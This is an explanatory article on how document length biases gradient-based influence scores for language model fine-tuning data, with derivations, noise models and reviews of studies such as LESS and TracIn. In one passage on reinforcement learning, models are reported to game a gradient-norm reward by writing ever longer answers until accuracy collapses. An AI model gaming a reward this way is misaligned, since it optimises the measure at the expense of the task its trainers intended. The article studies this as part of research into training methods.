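# Length bias in per-document gradient influence scores for language model training data

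## How a training document gets an influence score

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for a machine learning model's behaviour. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a language model's thousands or millions of examples would be expensive and slow, so researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the model. Each document's estimate, called its influence score, is a single number for how far training on that document moved the model towards some behaviour. Researchers use these scores to choose fine-tuning data, find mislabelled examples and trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

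Influence scores vary with document length. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a model may learn more from a long document than from a short one. Length bias is a dependence of scores or ranks on length that does not reflect the effect of training on the document. It comes from how the score is computed, and that computation starts with the loss.

### The loss and the tokens that count

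A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. For a document $z$ with $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it), adding up the token losses gives

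$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) sums the loss over a document's tokens, and notes that the loss is often averaged over tokens instead. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses the mean. This choice determines whether length bias favors long or short documents.

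The loss doesn't always include every token. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, a document usually consists of a prompt and a response. Developers commonly mask the prompt, which means they set the loss on its tokens to zero. *Command A* (2025), the report on a model from the company Cohere, describes this practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to produce the answer, not to predict the user's question. The model still uses the prompt as context when it predicts the response.

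The length $T$ therefore counts only response tokens, and it can be much smaller than the length of the full text. In FLAN V2, one of the four instruction datasets that Xia and colleagues use, the average prompt has about 356 tokens and the average response has 31. In Open Assistant 1, the averages are 35 and 213. Measured by $T$, FLAN V2 has the shorter documents on average, even though its prompts are much longer.

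### Gradients

The gradient of the loss on a document is a vector with one entry for each model parameter. Each entry is the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes when the parameter changes slightly. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how steeply the loss rises in the gradient's direction.

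Each token in the loss has its own gradient. A document's summed gradient is the sum of its token gradients, and its averaged gradient is that sum divided by $T$. Grosse and colleagues point out that the gradient at one position also contains information from earlier tokens, through the model's internal activations, and from later tokens, through backpropagated errors. The token gradients are therefore not independent contributions, and a large one does not necessarily mean that the model learned from that particular token.

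### One training step, and then many

Suppose that training takes a single step on document $z$ by stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule. Write $g(z)$ for the document's gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The new parameters are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(z).$$

Now take a query $q$, a piece of text whose probability is of interest. For a small step, the change in its loss is approximately the slope of that loss multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

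$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \approx g(q)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \approx -\eta\; g(q)\cdot g(z).$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is $(1, 2)$, the document gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.01. The inner product is 5, so one step on the document lowers the query loss by about 0.05. A second document with gradient $(-2, 0.5)$ has an inner product of $-1$ with the query gradient, so one step on it raises the query loss by about 0.01. If the first document's gradient were $(6, 2)$, which has the same direction and twice the norm, its score would double.

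*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method based on this calculation. In its ideal version, the influence of a document $z$ is the total amount by which the query loss falls over all the training steps that use $z$. If each step uses only one document, the influences of all documents add up exactly to the fall in query loss between the start and end of training.

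The ideal version is impractical, since it requires the query to be known before training starts. Garima and colleagues therefore work from checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training. With $k$ checkpoints, and $g_i$ for gradients at checkpoint $i$, the practical score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_i(q)\cdot g_i(z).$$

The formula assumes that training used each document once between consecutive checkpoints. It can also score a document that was never in the training set, in which case the score estimates the effect the document would have had if training had used it at those points.

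Garima and colleagues tested the one-step formula on a network of 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, which is good evidence that the formula is accurate for a network of this size. Using checkpoints is a further approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only a selection of them may make the estimate less accurate. Language models also usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to running averages of past gradients. Xia and colleagues account for this by replacing $g(z)$ with Adam's update, which leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged.

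A high score means that the document pushes the model towards the behaviour. When the inner product is positive, training on the document lowers the loss on the query, so the model gives the query text a higher probability. Garima and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

### What influence functions add

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, start from a different counterfactual. Koh and Liang, who brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), suppose that training has reached its optimum and consider how that optimum would shift if one document carried slightly more weight. Under the sign convention above, the answer is

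$$g(q)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse damps movement in directions where the rest of the data hold the parameters firmly in place, and amplifies movement where the loss is flat. (Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, because they measure the change in test loss, so in their paper a helpful document gets a negative value.)

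Inverting the Hessian exactly is infeasible for a large model because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Grosse and colleagues used a structured approximation of the inverse for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that others leave the Hessian out, which reduces the score to the plain inner product.

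Li and colleagues are sceptical of both versions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a mixture in which about 8% of the documents were harmful, and checked whether the scores traced harmful responses back to those documents. The plain inner product succeeded 0.1% of the time and one Hessian-based method 0.3%, compared with 97.7% for a simple comparison of the model's internal representations. The test assumes that the harmful documents were the influential ones, which is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining. Their stronger, more general objection is that scores of this kind measure how much the parameters move, and parameters can move without much change in behaviour.

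Document length affects both families of method in the same way. The document enters the formula only through $g(z)$, with or without a matrix in front, so doubling $g(z)$ doubles the score.

### Making the gradients small enough to store

A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, about seven billion for Llama-2-7B, and the method needs a gradient for every document at every checkpoint. Two techniques shrink these gradients. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and instead trains small added matrices, which hold 135 million parameters in Xia and colleagues' set-up, or 1.95% of the model. Random projection then multiplies each gradient by a large matrix of random signs to produce a vector of 8,192 numbers. A theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that such projections approximately preserve inner products, up to a constant factor.

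For some 270,000 documents and four checkpoints, the projected gradients of Xia and colleagues take up 17.7 gigabytes, whereas the unprojected LoRA gradients would need about 290 terabytes at the same precision. Computing the projected gradients takes 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but ranking the whole collection against a new query then takes less than a minute. Projection does not correct for length, however, because a projection that preserves inner products also preserves norms. A document whose gradient is large because of its length still has a large gradient after projection.

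### From a trait to a query

So far the query has been a given piece of text. No single sentence contains a behavioural trait such as malice or flattery, so the usual solution is to let the model exhibit the trait and use what it writes as the query.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the procedure for conventional influence functions. They put test questions to the fine-tuned model and collect its responses. A second language model, acting as judge, scores each response for the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. They rank the responses by this score, compute the gradient of the loss on each of the top $K$, and average the results. With $r_1,\dots,r_K$ for the chosen responses, the query gradient is

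$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g(r_j),$$

and, with the Hessian left out, the score of a training document is the raw inner product $\bar g\cdot g(z)$. This equals the average of the $K$ scores that the document would get against each response separately. Sorting all the training documents by it produces the ranking. The chosen responses and their gradient together make up the trait query.

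*Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds its queries in much the same way for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly. The judge, Claude 5 Opus, keeps only responses that clearly show misaligned behaviour. The study also finds that the gradients a model computes on its own responses do not always carry over to another model's responses, which is a reason to sample the query from the model under investigation.

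A trait query is an imperfect stand-in for the trait because it gives high scores to documents that make its particular responses more probable, including their wording and layout. Kowal and colleagues warn that a query made from one example tends to retrieve documents that resemble it on the surface. Averaging over several responses should reduce the effect of each one's quirks, but it cannot remove features they all share. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats and compared the gradients. After a correction for noise, different tasks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, while the same task in formats of different kinds had a similarity near zero. If the responses in a trait query are all paragraphs of advice,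 some documents may therefore rank at the top because they are also paragraphs of advice.

### One number for three tokens or three hundred

Every document in the dataset receives its score this way, whatever its length. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports response lengths for Dolly, a collection of instructions with answers written by people. When the dataset was sorted by response length, one group of a thousand documents averaged three tokens per response, while the longest thousand responses ran from 173 to 321 tokens. In datasets that include worked reasoning or whole program files, responses can run to thousands of tokens. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mostly avoids this variation because developers usually cut the text into blocks of equal size, but in fine-tuning each response keeps its natural length.

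A single score can also hide differences between the tokens in a long document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether scores could recover the training documents known to underlie a model's answers. In one analysis, scores that averaged over all of a document's tokens recovered 1% of them. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, because the other tokens no longer diluted the scores of the relevant ones.

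A fine-tuning set may contain both a three-token answer and a three-hundred-token answer. The first answer's gradient combines three token gradients and the second's combines three hundred, but the ranking compares their scores as if they measured the same thing. The long answer may score higher because it taught the model more of the trait, or merely because it had more terms to add up. The short answer may score higher because it taught the trait strongly, or because its divisor was small.

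## How summing or averaging token losses changes the gradient norm

The norm of the summed gradient is three times that of the averaged gradient for the three-token answer, and three hundred times for the three-hundred-token answer. The two gradients point in the same direction, so the choice between summing and averaging changes only how strongly a document appears to affect the model.

If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on token $t$, the summed gradient for a document of $T$ tokens is $G=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$ and the averaged gradient is $A=G/T$.

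Each $g_t$ corresponds to one prediction, and $T$ is the number of predictions. Grosse and colleagues break a document into a series of predictions, each with a token to predict and the preceding text as input. Each token is therefore the target of one prediction and part of the input to all later ones.

How the summed and averaged norms change with length depends on how closely the token gradients align. Suppose a document has $T$ tokens and every token gradient has norm 1. If the gradients all point the same way, the summed norm is $T$ and the averaged norm is 1 at every length. If they are all perpendicular, the summed norm is $\sqrt{T}$ and the averaged norm is $1/\sqrt{T}$. The averaged norm falls below 1 only when the token gradients point in different directions.

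### A shared direction plus noise

Xia and colleagues sketch a simple model of this partial agreement. Every token gradient in a document consists of a direction $m$ that all its tokens share, set perhaps by the topic, and a random deviation:

$$g_t = m+\varepsilon_t.$$

The deviations $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of $s^2$. This treats tokens the way theorists often treat examples in a training batch, where each example's gradient is the gradient of the whole batch plus noise, and adding examples averages the noise away.

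The norms follow from expanding the square of the summed gradient, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}|G|^2 = T^2|m|^2 + 2T\sum_t m\cdot\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t] + \sum_t\sum_u \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t\cdot\varepsilon_u].$$

The middle term is zero because the deviations have mean zero. In the double sum, independence removes every pair of different tokens and leaves $T$ terms of size $s^2$. Dividing by $T^2$ then gives the averaged version:

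$$\mathbb{E}|G|^2 = T^2|m|^2+Ts^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}|A|^2=|m|^2+\frac{s^2}{T}.$$

For example, let $|m|=1$ and $s^2=100$, so a single token's noise is ten times as long as the shared direction. The norms below are the square roots of these expected squared norms.

| Length $T$ | Shared part of the squared averaged norm | Noise part | Averaged norm | Summed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 33 |
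| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1,049 |

With the same values, averaging the token losses gives a gradient norm of 5.9 for the three-token answer and 1.2 for the three-hundred-token answer, so the short answer's norm is about five times as large. Summing them gives norms of 18 and 346, so the long answer's norm is about twenty times as large. In this calculation, the two answers differ only in length.

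The two parts of the squared norm are equal at the length $T^*=s^2/|m|^2$, which is 100 tokens here. In documents much shorter than $T^*$, noise dominates: the averaged norm falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the summed norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. In much longer documents the shared direction dominates, so the averaged norm levels off at $|m|$ and the summed norm grows in proportion to $T$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the averaged norm at length $T$ is

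$$-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{T^*}{T+T^*},$$

and the slope of the summed norm is larger by exactly 1. Under this model, then, the averaged norm never falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the growth of the summed norm always lies between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T$.

Length distorts averaged norms mostly among short documents, and the averaged norm hardly depends on length once documents are well past $T^*$. Summed norms depend on length at every document length, and the dependence becomes stronger as documents grow.

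### When the tokens are related

Xia and colleagues question their model's assumption that the noise in each token is independent, because the tokens of a text are related in meaning. They suggest modeling each text's tokens as generated from a hidden topic vector, which would make the token gradients correlated. They don't carry out that analysis, but the effect on the norm is easy to work out for some simple patterns of correlation.

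Suppose first that every pair of tokens has the same correlation $c$, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t\cdot\varepsilon_u]=cs^2$ for any two different tokens. The squared averaged norm becomes

$$|m|^2+cs^2+\frac{(1-c)s^2}{T}.$$

Part of the noise now remains after averaging, however long the document is. With $c=0.05$ and the other values as before, the averaged norms at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens are 3.9, 2.6 and 2.5. A correlation of only 5% reduces the total decline from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.6. Noise common to the whole document behaves like an addition to $m$, so the norms alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

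Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes averaging less effective at removing noise. If the correlation is 0.8 for adjacent tokens, 0.64 for tokens two apart and so on, the averaged norms are 7.4, 3.1 and 1.4. Ten consecutive tokens have much the same noise, so averaging them removes little of it. In a long document, the noise still shrinks with length at the usual rate, but it is as large as if the document had only a ninth as many tokens, so the norm levels off at around 900 tokens instead of 100.

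Correlations can also fade slowly, in proportion to $d^{-a}$ for tokens a distance $d$ apart, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The noise in the averaged gradient then shrinks as $T^{-a/2}$, which is slower than $1/\sqrt{T}$ at every length. Positive correlation therefore makes averaging less effective, and how far the correlation reaches determines whether the norm declines less overall or declines later.

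### Easy tokens and surprising ones

The noise model also wrongly assumes that tokens are interchangeable. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the language model's output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The entry for the correct token is $-0.5$ if the language model gave it a probability of 0.5, and $-0.01$ if the probability was 0.99. The parameter gradient is this error vector passed back through the network, so a token that the language model already predicts well contributes very little.

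Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, suggest that longer responses contain a larger share of such unimportant tokens. They offer this as an intuition for the norms they measured, without testing it. To see what it would do, suppose that only a fraction $f$ of the tokens have gradients of the form $m+\varepsilon_t$ and the rest have gradients near zero. The squared averaged norm is then

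$$f^2|m|^2+\frac{f s^2}{T}.$$

A constant $f$ shrinks the norms of long and short documents alike. If $f$ falls with length, however, the averaged norm no longer levels off at $|m|$, and it can fall faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. In an extreme case, every document has ten informative tokens and the rest are trivial. The summed norm is then 33 whether the document has 10 tokens or 1,000, while the averaged norm drops from 3.3 at 10 tokens to 0.033 at 1,000. Real responses are presumably much less extreme, since later sentences usually add new information.

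In their work on risk scores for fine-tuning data, Wang and colleagues found that the first and final tokens of short responses consistently had high loss, while the tokens between them had normal loss. They attribute the high loss on the final token, which marks the end of the response, to the language model having learned typical answer lengths from mostly longer responses. The model therefore assigns a low probability to an ending after only a few tokens.

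In a short response, averaging spreads these spikes over very few tokens. If two positions had a loss of 5 and all the others a loss of 1, the average would be 3.7 for a three-token response and 1.03 for a three-hundred-token one. High loss tends to mean a large gradient, and Wang and colleagues attribute the large gradients of short responses to this effect. The effect would appear even if token gradients contained no noise.

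The explanations have different implications for influence scores. Random noise increases the norm of a short document's gradient mostly in directions unrelated to any particular query. A surprising end token has a systematic effect, since training on many short responses would teach the language model to stop early. Recomputing the norms without the first and last tokens would show how much of the length dependence comes from those tokens.

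### What researchers have measured

Directly separating the direction that token gradients share from their noise would require computing each token's gradient separately. Xia and colleagues rule this out because it would take an extremely large amount of computation for language models, and the available evidence is mainly norms for whole documents.

In 2024 Xia and colleagues plotted gradient norms against response length for their instruction datasets and found a strong negative correlation in each one. Their study included Llama-2-7B among its models. They called this a well-known problem for influence methods that average token gradients, as theirs did. The noise model also predicts a negative correlation under averaging. They didn't fit a curve, so their plots support a decline but don't establish its rate.

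The updates that Adam would make also shrank rapidly with length. Adam's rescaling of each parameter's step does not remove the effect, because Xia and colleagues take the running averages behind it from a short warm-up run. The rescaling is therefore nearly the same for every document, and a document with a larger gradient still gets a larger update.

Panigrahi and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small student model trains on text written by a larger teacher, and found that the norm of the student's averaged gradient fell roughly as $1/\log T$. They used students of one to three billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and 15 teachers that wrote solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K (primary-school level) and MATH (competition level).

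The teachers' average response lengths ranged only from 138 to 332 tokens on GSM8K and from 342 to 785 on MATH, although individual responses varied more widely. Between 138 and 332 tokens, $1/\log T$ falls by 15% and $1/\sqrt{T}$ by 35%. The noise model's prediction with $T^*=100$ falls by 13%, so it would be hard to distinguish from $1/\log T$ in this range.

The responses also differed in much more than length. The Gemma teachers wrote the shortest solutions, and the students' gradients on them were still very large after Panigrahi and colleagues multiplied each gradient by $\log T$ to offset the decline with length. Either the logarithm understates the effect of length on these responses, or terse solutions are harder for the students for other reasons. Gradients were also larger on responses sampled at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. A fit across different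 teachers' responses therefore mixes the effect of length with that of style and quality.

The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes a third description of the decline, a power law, to a 2025 paper on dynamic data selection by Zige Wang, Qi Zhu and others. According to the survey, that paper's theoretical analysis shows the gradient norm decreasing as $O(N^{-q})$, where $N$ is the sequence length. The survey gives no value for $q$, so the formula cannot predict how much larger a short document's gradient should be.

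In *ClusterUCB*, a later paper with the same first author, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B and the same eight training datasets as the earlier work. The datasets include human-written instructions, chat transcripts, mathematics and code. They call the resulting preference for short documents "selection length bias". The survey presents the power law as a theoretical result rather than a curve fitted to these datasets, so it provides no measured rate to compare with the $1/\log T$ fit.

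There is also evidence from reinforcement learning. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with a reward based on the gradient norm of the averaged loss, multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$. Without the $\sqrt{T}$ factor, the models' answers kept getting longer and accuracy collapsed, especially for the smaller model. Evidently, length affected the uncorrected norm enough that the models could increase their reward by writing longer answers. The experiment does not establish that the norm falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, since another correction might have stopped the growth equally well.

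### Where the curves disagree

The table compares the proposed forms by how much the averaged norm shrinks when a document becomes ten times as long. It uses $q=1/4$ as an arbitrary example of a slower power law and $T^*=100$ for the noise model.

| Form of the decline | From 10 to 100 tokens | From 100 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 3.2 times smaller | 3.2 | 3.2 |
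| $T^{-1/4}$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $1/\log T$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Shared direction plus independent noise | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 |

A power law has the same ratio in every column. The logarithm and the noise model both flatten as documents grow, but the noise model levels off while the logarithm keeps falling slowly. The two curves stay close up to 1,000 tokens and would look much alike over the lengths that Panigrahi and colleagues studied, so the $1/\log T$ fit is weak evidence against independent noise.

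The forms are incompatible at extreme lengths. As length grows, the noise model never falls below $|m|$, while $1/\log T$ and every power law with positive $q$ approach zero. $1/\log T$ does so more slowly than any power law, so if it held at all lengths, the bound $O(N^{-q})$ would be false for every positive $q$. The logarithmic formula also fails for very short responses. It gives an infinite norm for a one-token response, because $\log 1=0$, and below about seven tokens it falls faster with length than independent noise allows.

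Plotting the squared averaged norm against $1/T$ tests the noise model more directly. The model predicts a straight line with slope $s^2$ and intercept $|m|^2$, assuming that $m$ and $s^2$ are similar in short and long documents. Truncating the same responses at several lengths would keep the author and task fixed, though later tokens may still be easier to predict than earlier ones.

For fine-tuning data, short lengths matter most because the curves are steepest and the measurements are fewest there. If the curves are extended down to three tokens, $1/\sqrt{T}$ makes the averaged norm of a three-token answer 10 times that of a three-hundred-token answer. The ratio is about 5 under both the logarithm and the noise model, and about 3 under $T^{-1/4}$.

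## Which documents a raw inner product puts first

If the query gradient has norm 1, a document's influence score is its own gradient norm multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A large norm magnifies the cosine, which may be positive, negative or close to zero. A short answer whose averaged gradient has five times the norm of a long answer's will therefore not necessarily score five times as high. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that gradient norms can differ by several orders of magnitude within one training set. It accepts that large gradients do affect training, but argues that existing estimators often give the norm too much weight.

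### Averaging puts short documents at both ends

The argument here is reasoning from the noise model of the previous section, not a measurement. In that model each token gradient is a shared direction $m$ plus an independent deviation $\varepsilon_t$. Taking the inner product with the query gradient $q$ turns each token into a single number, and the document's score is the average of those numbers:

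$$q\cdot A = q\cdot m + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q\cdot\varepsilon_t.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $q\cdot\varepsilon_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\cdot A]=q\cdot m,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(q\cdot A)=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The expected score does not depend on length, because the noise that inflates short documents' norms averages out over many documents. In any one document, however, the noise raises or lowers the score, and its effect is larger when there are fewer tokens to average over. For the same reason, a hospital with 15 births a day has about 55 days a year on which more than 60% of the babies are boys, while one with 45 births a day has about 25. The smaller hospital also has more days with an unusually high share of girls.

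The effect is strongest at the top and bottom of a ranking, which are the parts people look at. Suppose a tenth of the documents in a dataset have 10 tokens and the rest have 100, the noise is normally distributed with $\sigma=1$, and every document has the same expected score. The 10-token documents then make up just over half of the top 5% of the list and more than 99% of the top 1%. They make up the same shares of the bottom 5% and 1%. In a large dataset, almost all of the first hundred entries would be short documents, although every document in this example has the same influence.

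Real documents differ in their expected scores, so their ranks reflect both these differences and noise. If the expected scores have variance $\tau^2$ across the dataset, the two contribute equally to the variance in scores at a length of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ tokens. The ranks of much longer documents mostly reflect real differences.

The size of $\sigma$ is hard to guess from gradient norms. If the token noise of the earlier example ($s^2=100$) were spread evenly over 8,192 dimensions, $\sigma$ would be only about 0.11, because nearly all the noise would be perpendicular to the query. Gradient noise is probably concentrated in far fewer directions, which would make $\sigma$ larger for queries that share those directions.

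Image data gives some evidence that examples with larger gradients rank at both extremes. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) computed influence scores for images of handwritten digits, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Without normalisation, images with larger gradients appeared among both the proponents and the opponents, and a strong proponent of a handwritten 5 could be a different digit mislabelled as 5. With normalisation, the top three proponents were 5s in a similar style. These images have no length, so the experiment supports only the link between gradient norm and rank.

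Large gradients also make the same documents appear for many queries. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that outliers with large gradients are common proponents before normalisation. If noise puts a short document near the top for one query, that document should be about equally likely to be near the bottom for an unrelated query. This is easy to check once the gradients are stored.

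The symmetry fails if the gradients of short documents have something systematic in common. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by unnormalised risk scores, the highest-scoring group averaged 12 response tokens and longer responses scored lower, so short responses gathered at one end of the ranking. The end tokens of short responses, which the model assigns low probability, could produce this pattern if the gradient on those tokens points towards the query.

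### Summing favours long documents with a weak, steady signal

Adding the token gradients instead of averaging them multiplies every score by $T$, so the expected score becomes $T\,(q\cdot m)$ and its standard deviation becomes $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Because the expected score grows faster than the standard deviation, a document whose tokens each push slightly towards the behaviour tends to rank higher the longer it is, while a long document whose tokens push slightly the other way sinks to the bottom.

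Abraham de Moivre published the square-root rule for the noise in 1730. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer describes how officials who weighed batches of new coins had for centuries set the permitted error in proportion to the batch's size. This allowed too much error in large batches, because random errors partly cancel.

Summing multiplies a document's signal and noise by the same number, so each score is no more reliable than under averaging. But summing changes how documents compare with each other, and long irrelevant ones also benefit. With $\sigma=1$, a 10-token document with a strong signal of 1 per token has an expected summed score of 10. The summed score of a 1,000-token document with no signal has a standard deviation of about 32, so it exceeds 10 more than a third of the time.

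### Three documents in two orders

This invented example shows both rankings. The query gradient has norm 1, and documents A, B and C have the lengths and averaged norms from the earlier table.

| Document | Tokens | Averaged norm | Averaged score | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | 100 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 22 |
| C | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 150 |

Averaging ranks them A, B, C and summing ranks them C, B, A.

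A's lead under averaging may be only noise. If $\sigma=0.5$, the standard deviations of the three averaged scores are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.016. A leads B by 0.08, about half the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, so another pair of documents with the same underlying signals could easily rank in the opposite order.

When gradients are summed, C's length nearly guarantees its lead. With a query of norm 1, a document's score cannot exceed its gradient norm. The summed gradients of A and B have norms of about 33 and 140, so neither document could match C's score of 150 even if its gradient pointed exactly along the query. C reaches 150 with a gradient that is mostly perpendicular to the query.

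### Decoys of twelve tokens

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares averaging and summing on the same documents. A four-billion-parameter model learned invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, from documents that averaged about 240 to 267 tokens. For every document, the training set also contained a decoy, a single line of about 12 tokens that copied the wording of the test query and ended in the same answer but concerned a different function. The test was whether the scores ranked the documents about the right function above all others.

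The raw inner product recovered 5% of the relevant documents with averaged gradients and 85% with summed gradients. The same change raised recovery from 18% to 99% for a method that includes an approximate Hessian. Summing instead of averaging multiplies a relevant document's score by roughly 240 and a decoy's by 12, which is enough to reverse most of the ranking.

These figures use a log-odds loss, which keeps a token's gradient from vanishing when the model predicts that token confidently. Under the ordinary loss, the averaged inner product recovered none of the relevant documents, partly because of length and partly because the model had nearly memorised them. Their tokens had an average probability above 99%, compared with 80% to 83% for the decoys, and this lowered their scores. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes this effect as a low-loss penalty. The log-odds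 loss removes most of this penalty, so its results show the effect of length more clearly.

Summing worked here because the relevant documents were longer than the decoys. If the decoys had been 2,400 tokens long, summing would have favoured them instead.

### Raw scores in data selection

Xia and colleagues tested averaged gradients on real fine-tuning data. They scored their pool of about 270,000 documents with Llama-2-7B, once by raw inner product and once by cosine similarity, which divides out the norms. Each time, they fine-tuned the model on the top 5% of documents for four epochs (passes through the data) and compared it with a model fine-tuned on a random 5%.

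The three target benchmarks were MMLU, TydiQA and BBH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and is scored by accuracy. In TydiQA, the model answers questions from a passage in one of several languages, and its answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit. BBH has difficult reasoning tasks for which the model writes out its reasoning, and its final answer must match the correct one exactly.

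| Target | Measure | Raw inner product | Cosine similarity | Random | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mean length in tokens | 11.3 | 15.1 | 105.4 | – |
| MMLU | Performance | 47.3 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| TydiQA | Mean length in tokens | 19.7 | 44.4 | 105.4 | – |
| TydiQA | Performance | 52.3 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 46.4 |
| BBH | Mean length in tokens | 19.0 | 101.2 | 105.4 | – |
| BBH | Performance | 37.4 | 41.5 | 38.9 | 38.3 |

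The raw inner product selected documents a fifth to a tenth as long as the pool's average, and models trained on them did about as well as models trained on random documents. The raw selection scored 0.8 points higher than random selection on MMLU and 0.4 points lower on TydiQA. Both differences are small, since scores from random selection varied with a standard deviation of about half a point. On BBH, the raw selection scored 1.5 points lower than random selection and slightly lower than the model without fine-tuning.

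Some of the shortness comes from the target's answer format rather than from length bias. Kim and colleagues examined the selections Xia and colleagues had made with cosine similarity and found that each over-represented the answer format of its target. Documents whose answer is a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, and documents with worked reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection. A multiple-choice target therefore leads to short answers being selected even when norms play no part, which is presumably why the cosine selection for MMLU averages only 15 tokens. BBH gives the clearest sign of length bias, because its target responses contain worked reasoning and the raw inner product still selected responses of 19 tokens.

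The selection rule probably made the bias worse. Xia and colleagues scored each document against every subtask of a benchmark separately and kept the highest score. Under the noise model, the highest of several scores tends to be larger when the scores are noisier, as they are for short documents. If the noise were independent across the 57 MMLU subjects, the expected highest score would exceed $q\cdot m$ by about $2.3\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.73 for a 10-token document and 0.23 for a 100-token one when $\sigma=1$. Short documents would then gather at the top of the list instead of at both ends. None of the pool's documents had a negative cosine score for MMLU, so a larger norm could only have raised a document's rank.

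The performance comparison has a confound, however. Every selection contained the same number of documents, 13,533 by Kim and colleagues' count, so the selections with short responses gave the model far fewer tokens to learn from. Multiplying by the mean lengths gives these totals for one pass through the data:

| Target | Raw inner product | Cosine similarity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 153,000 tokens | 204,000 | 1,426,000 |
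| TydiQA | 267,000 | 601,000 | 1,426,000 |
| BBH | 257,000 | 1,370,000 | 1,426,000 |

For BBH, the model trained on the cosine selection saw more than five times as many response tokens as the model trained on the raw selection. Its 4.1-point advantage could come from better documents, more text, or both. Xia and colleagues suggest a related reason, that training only on short sequences keeps a model from learning to write long answers.

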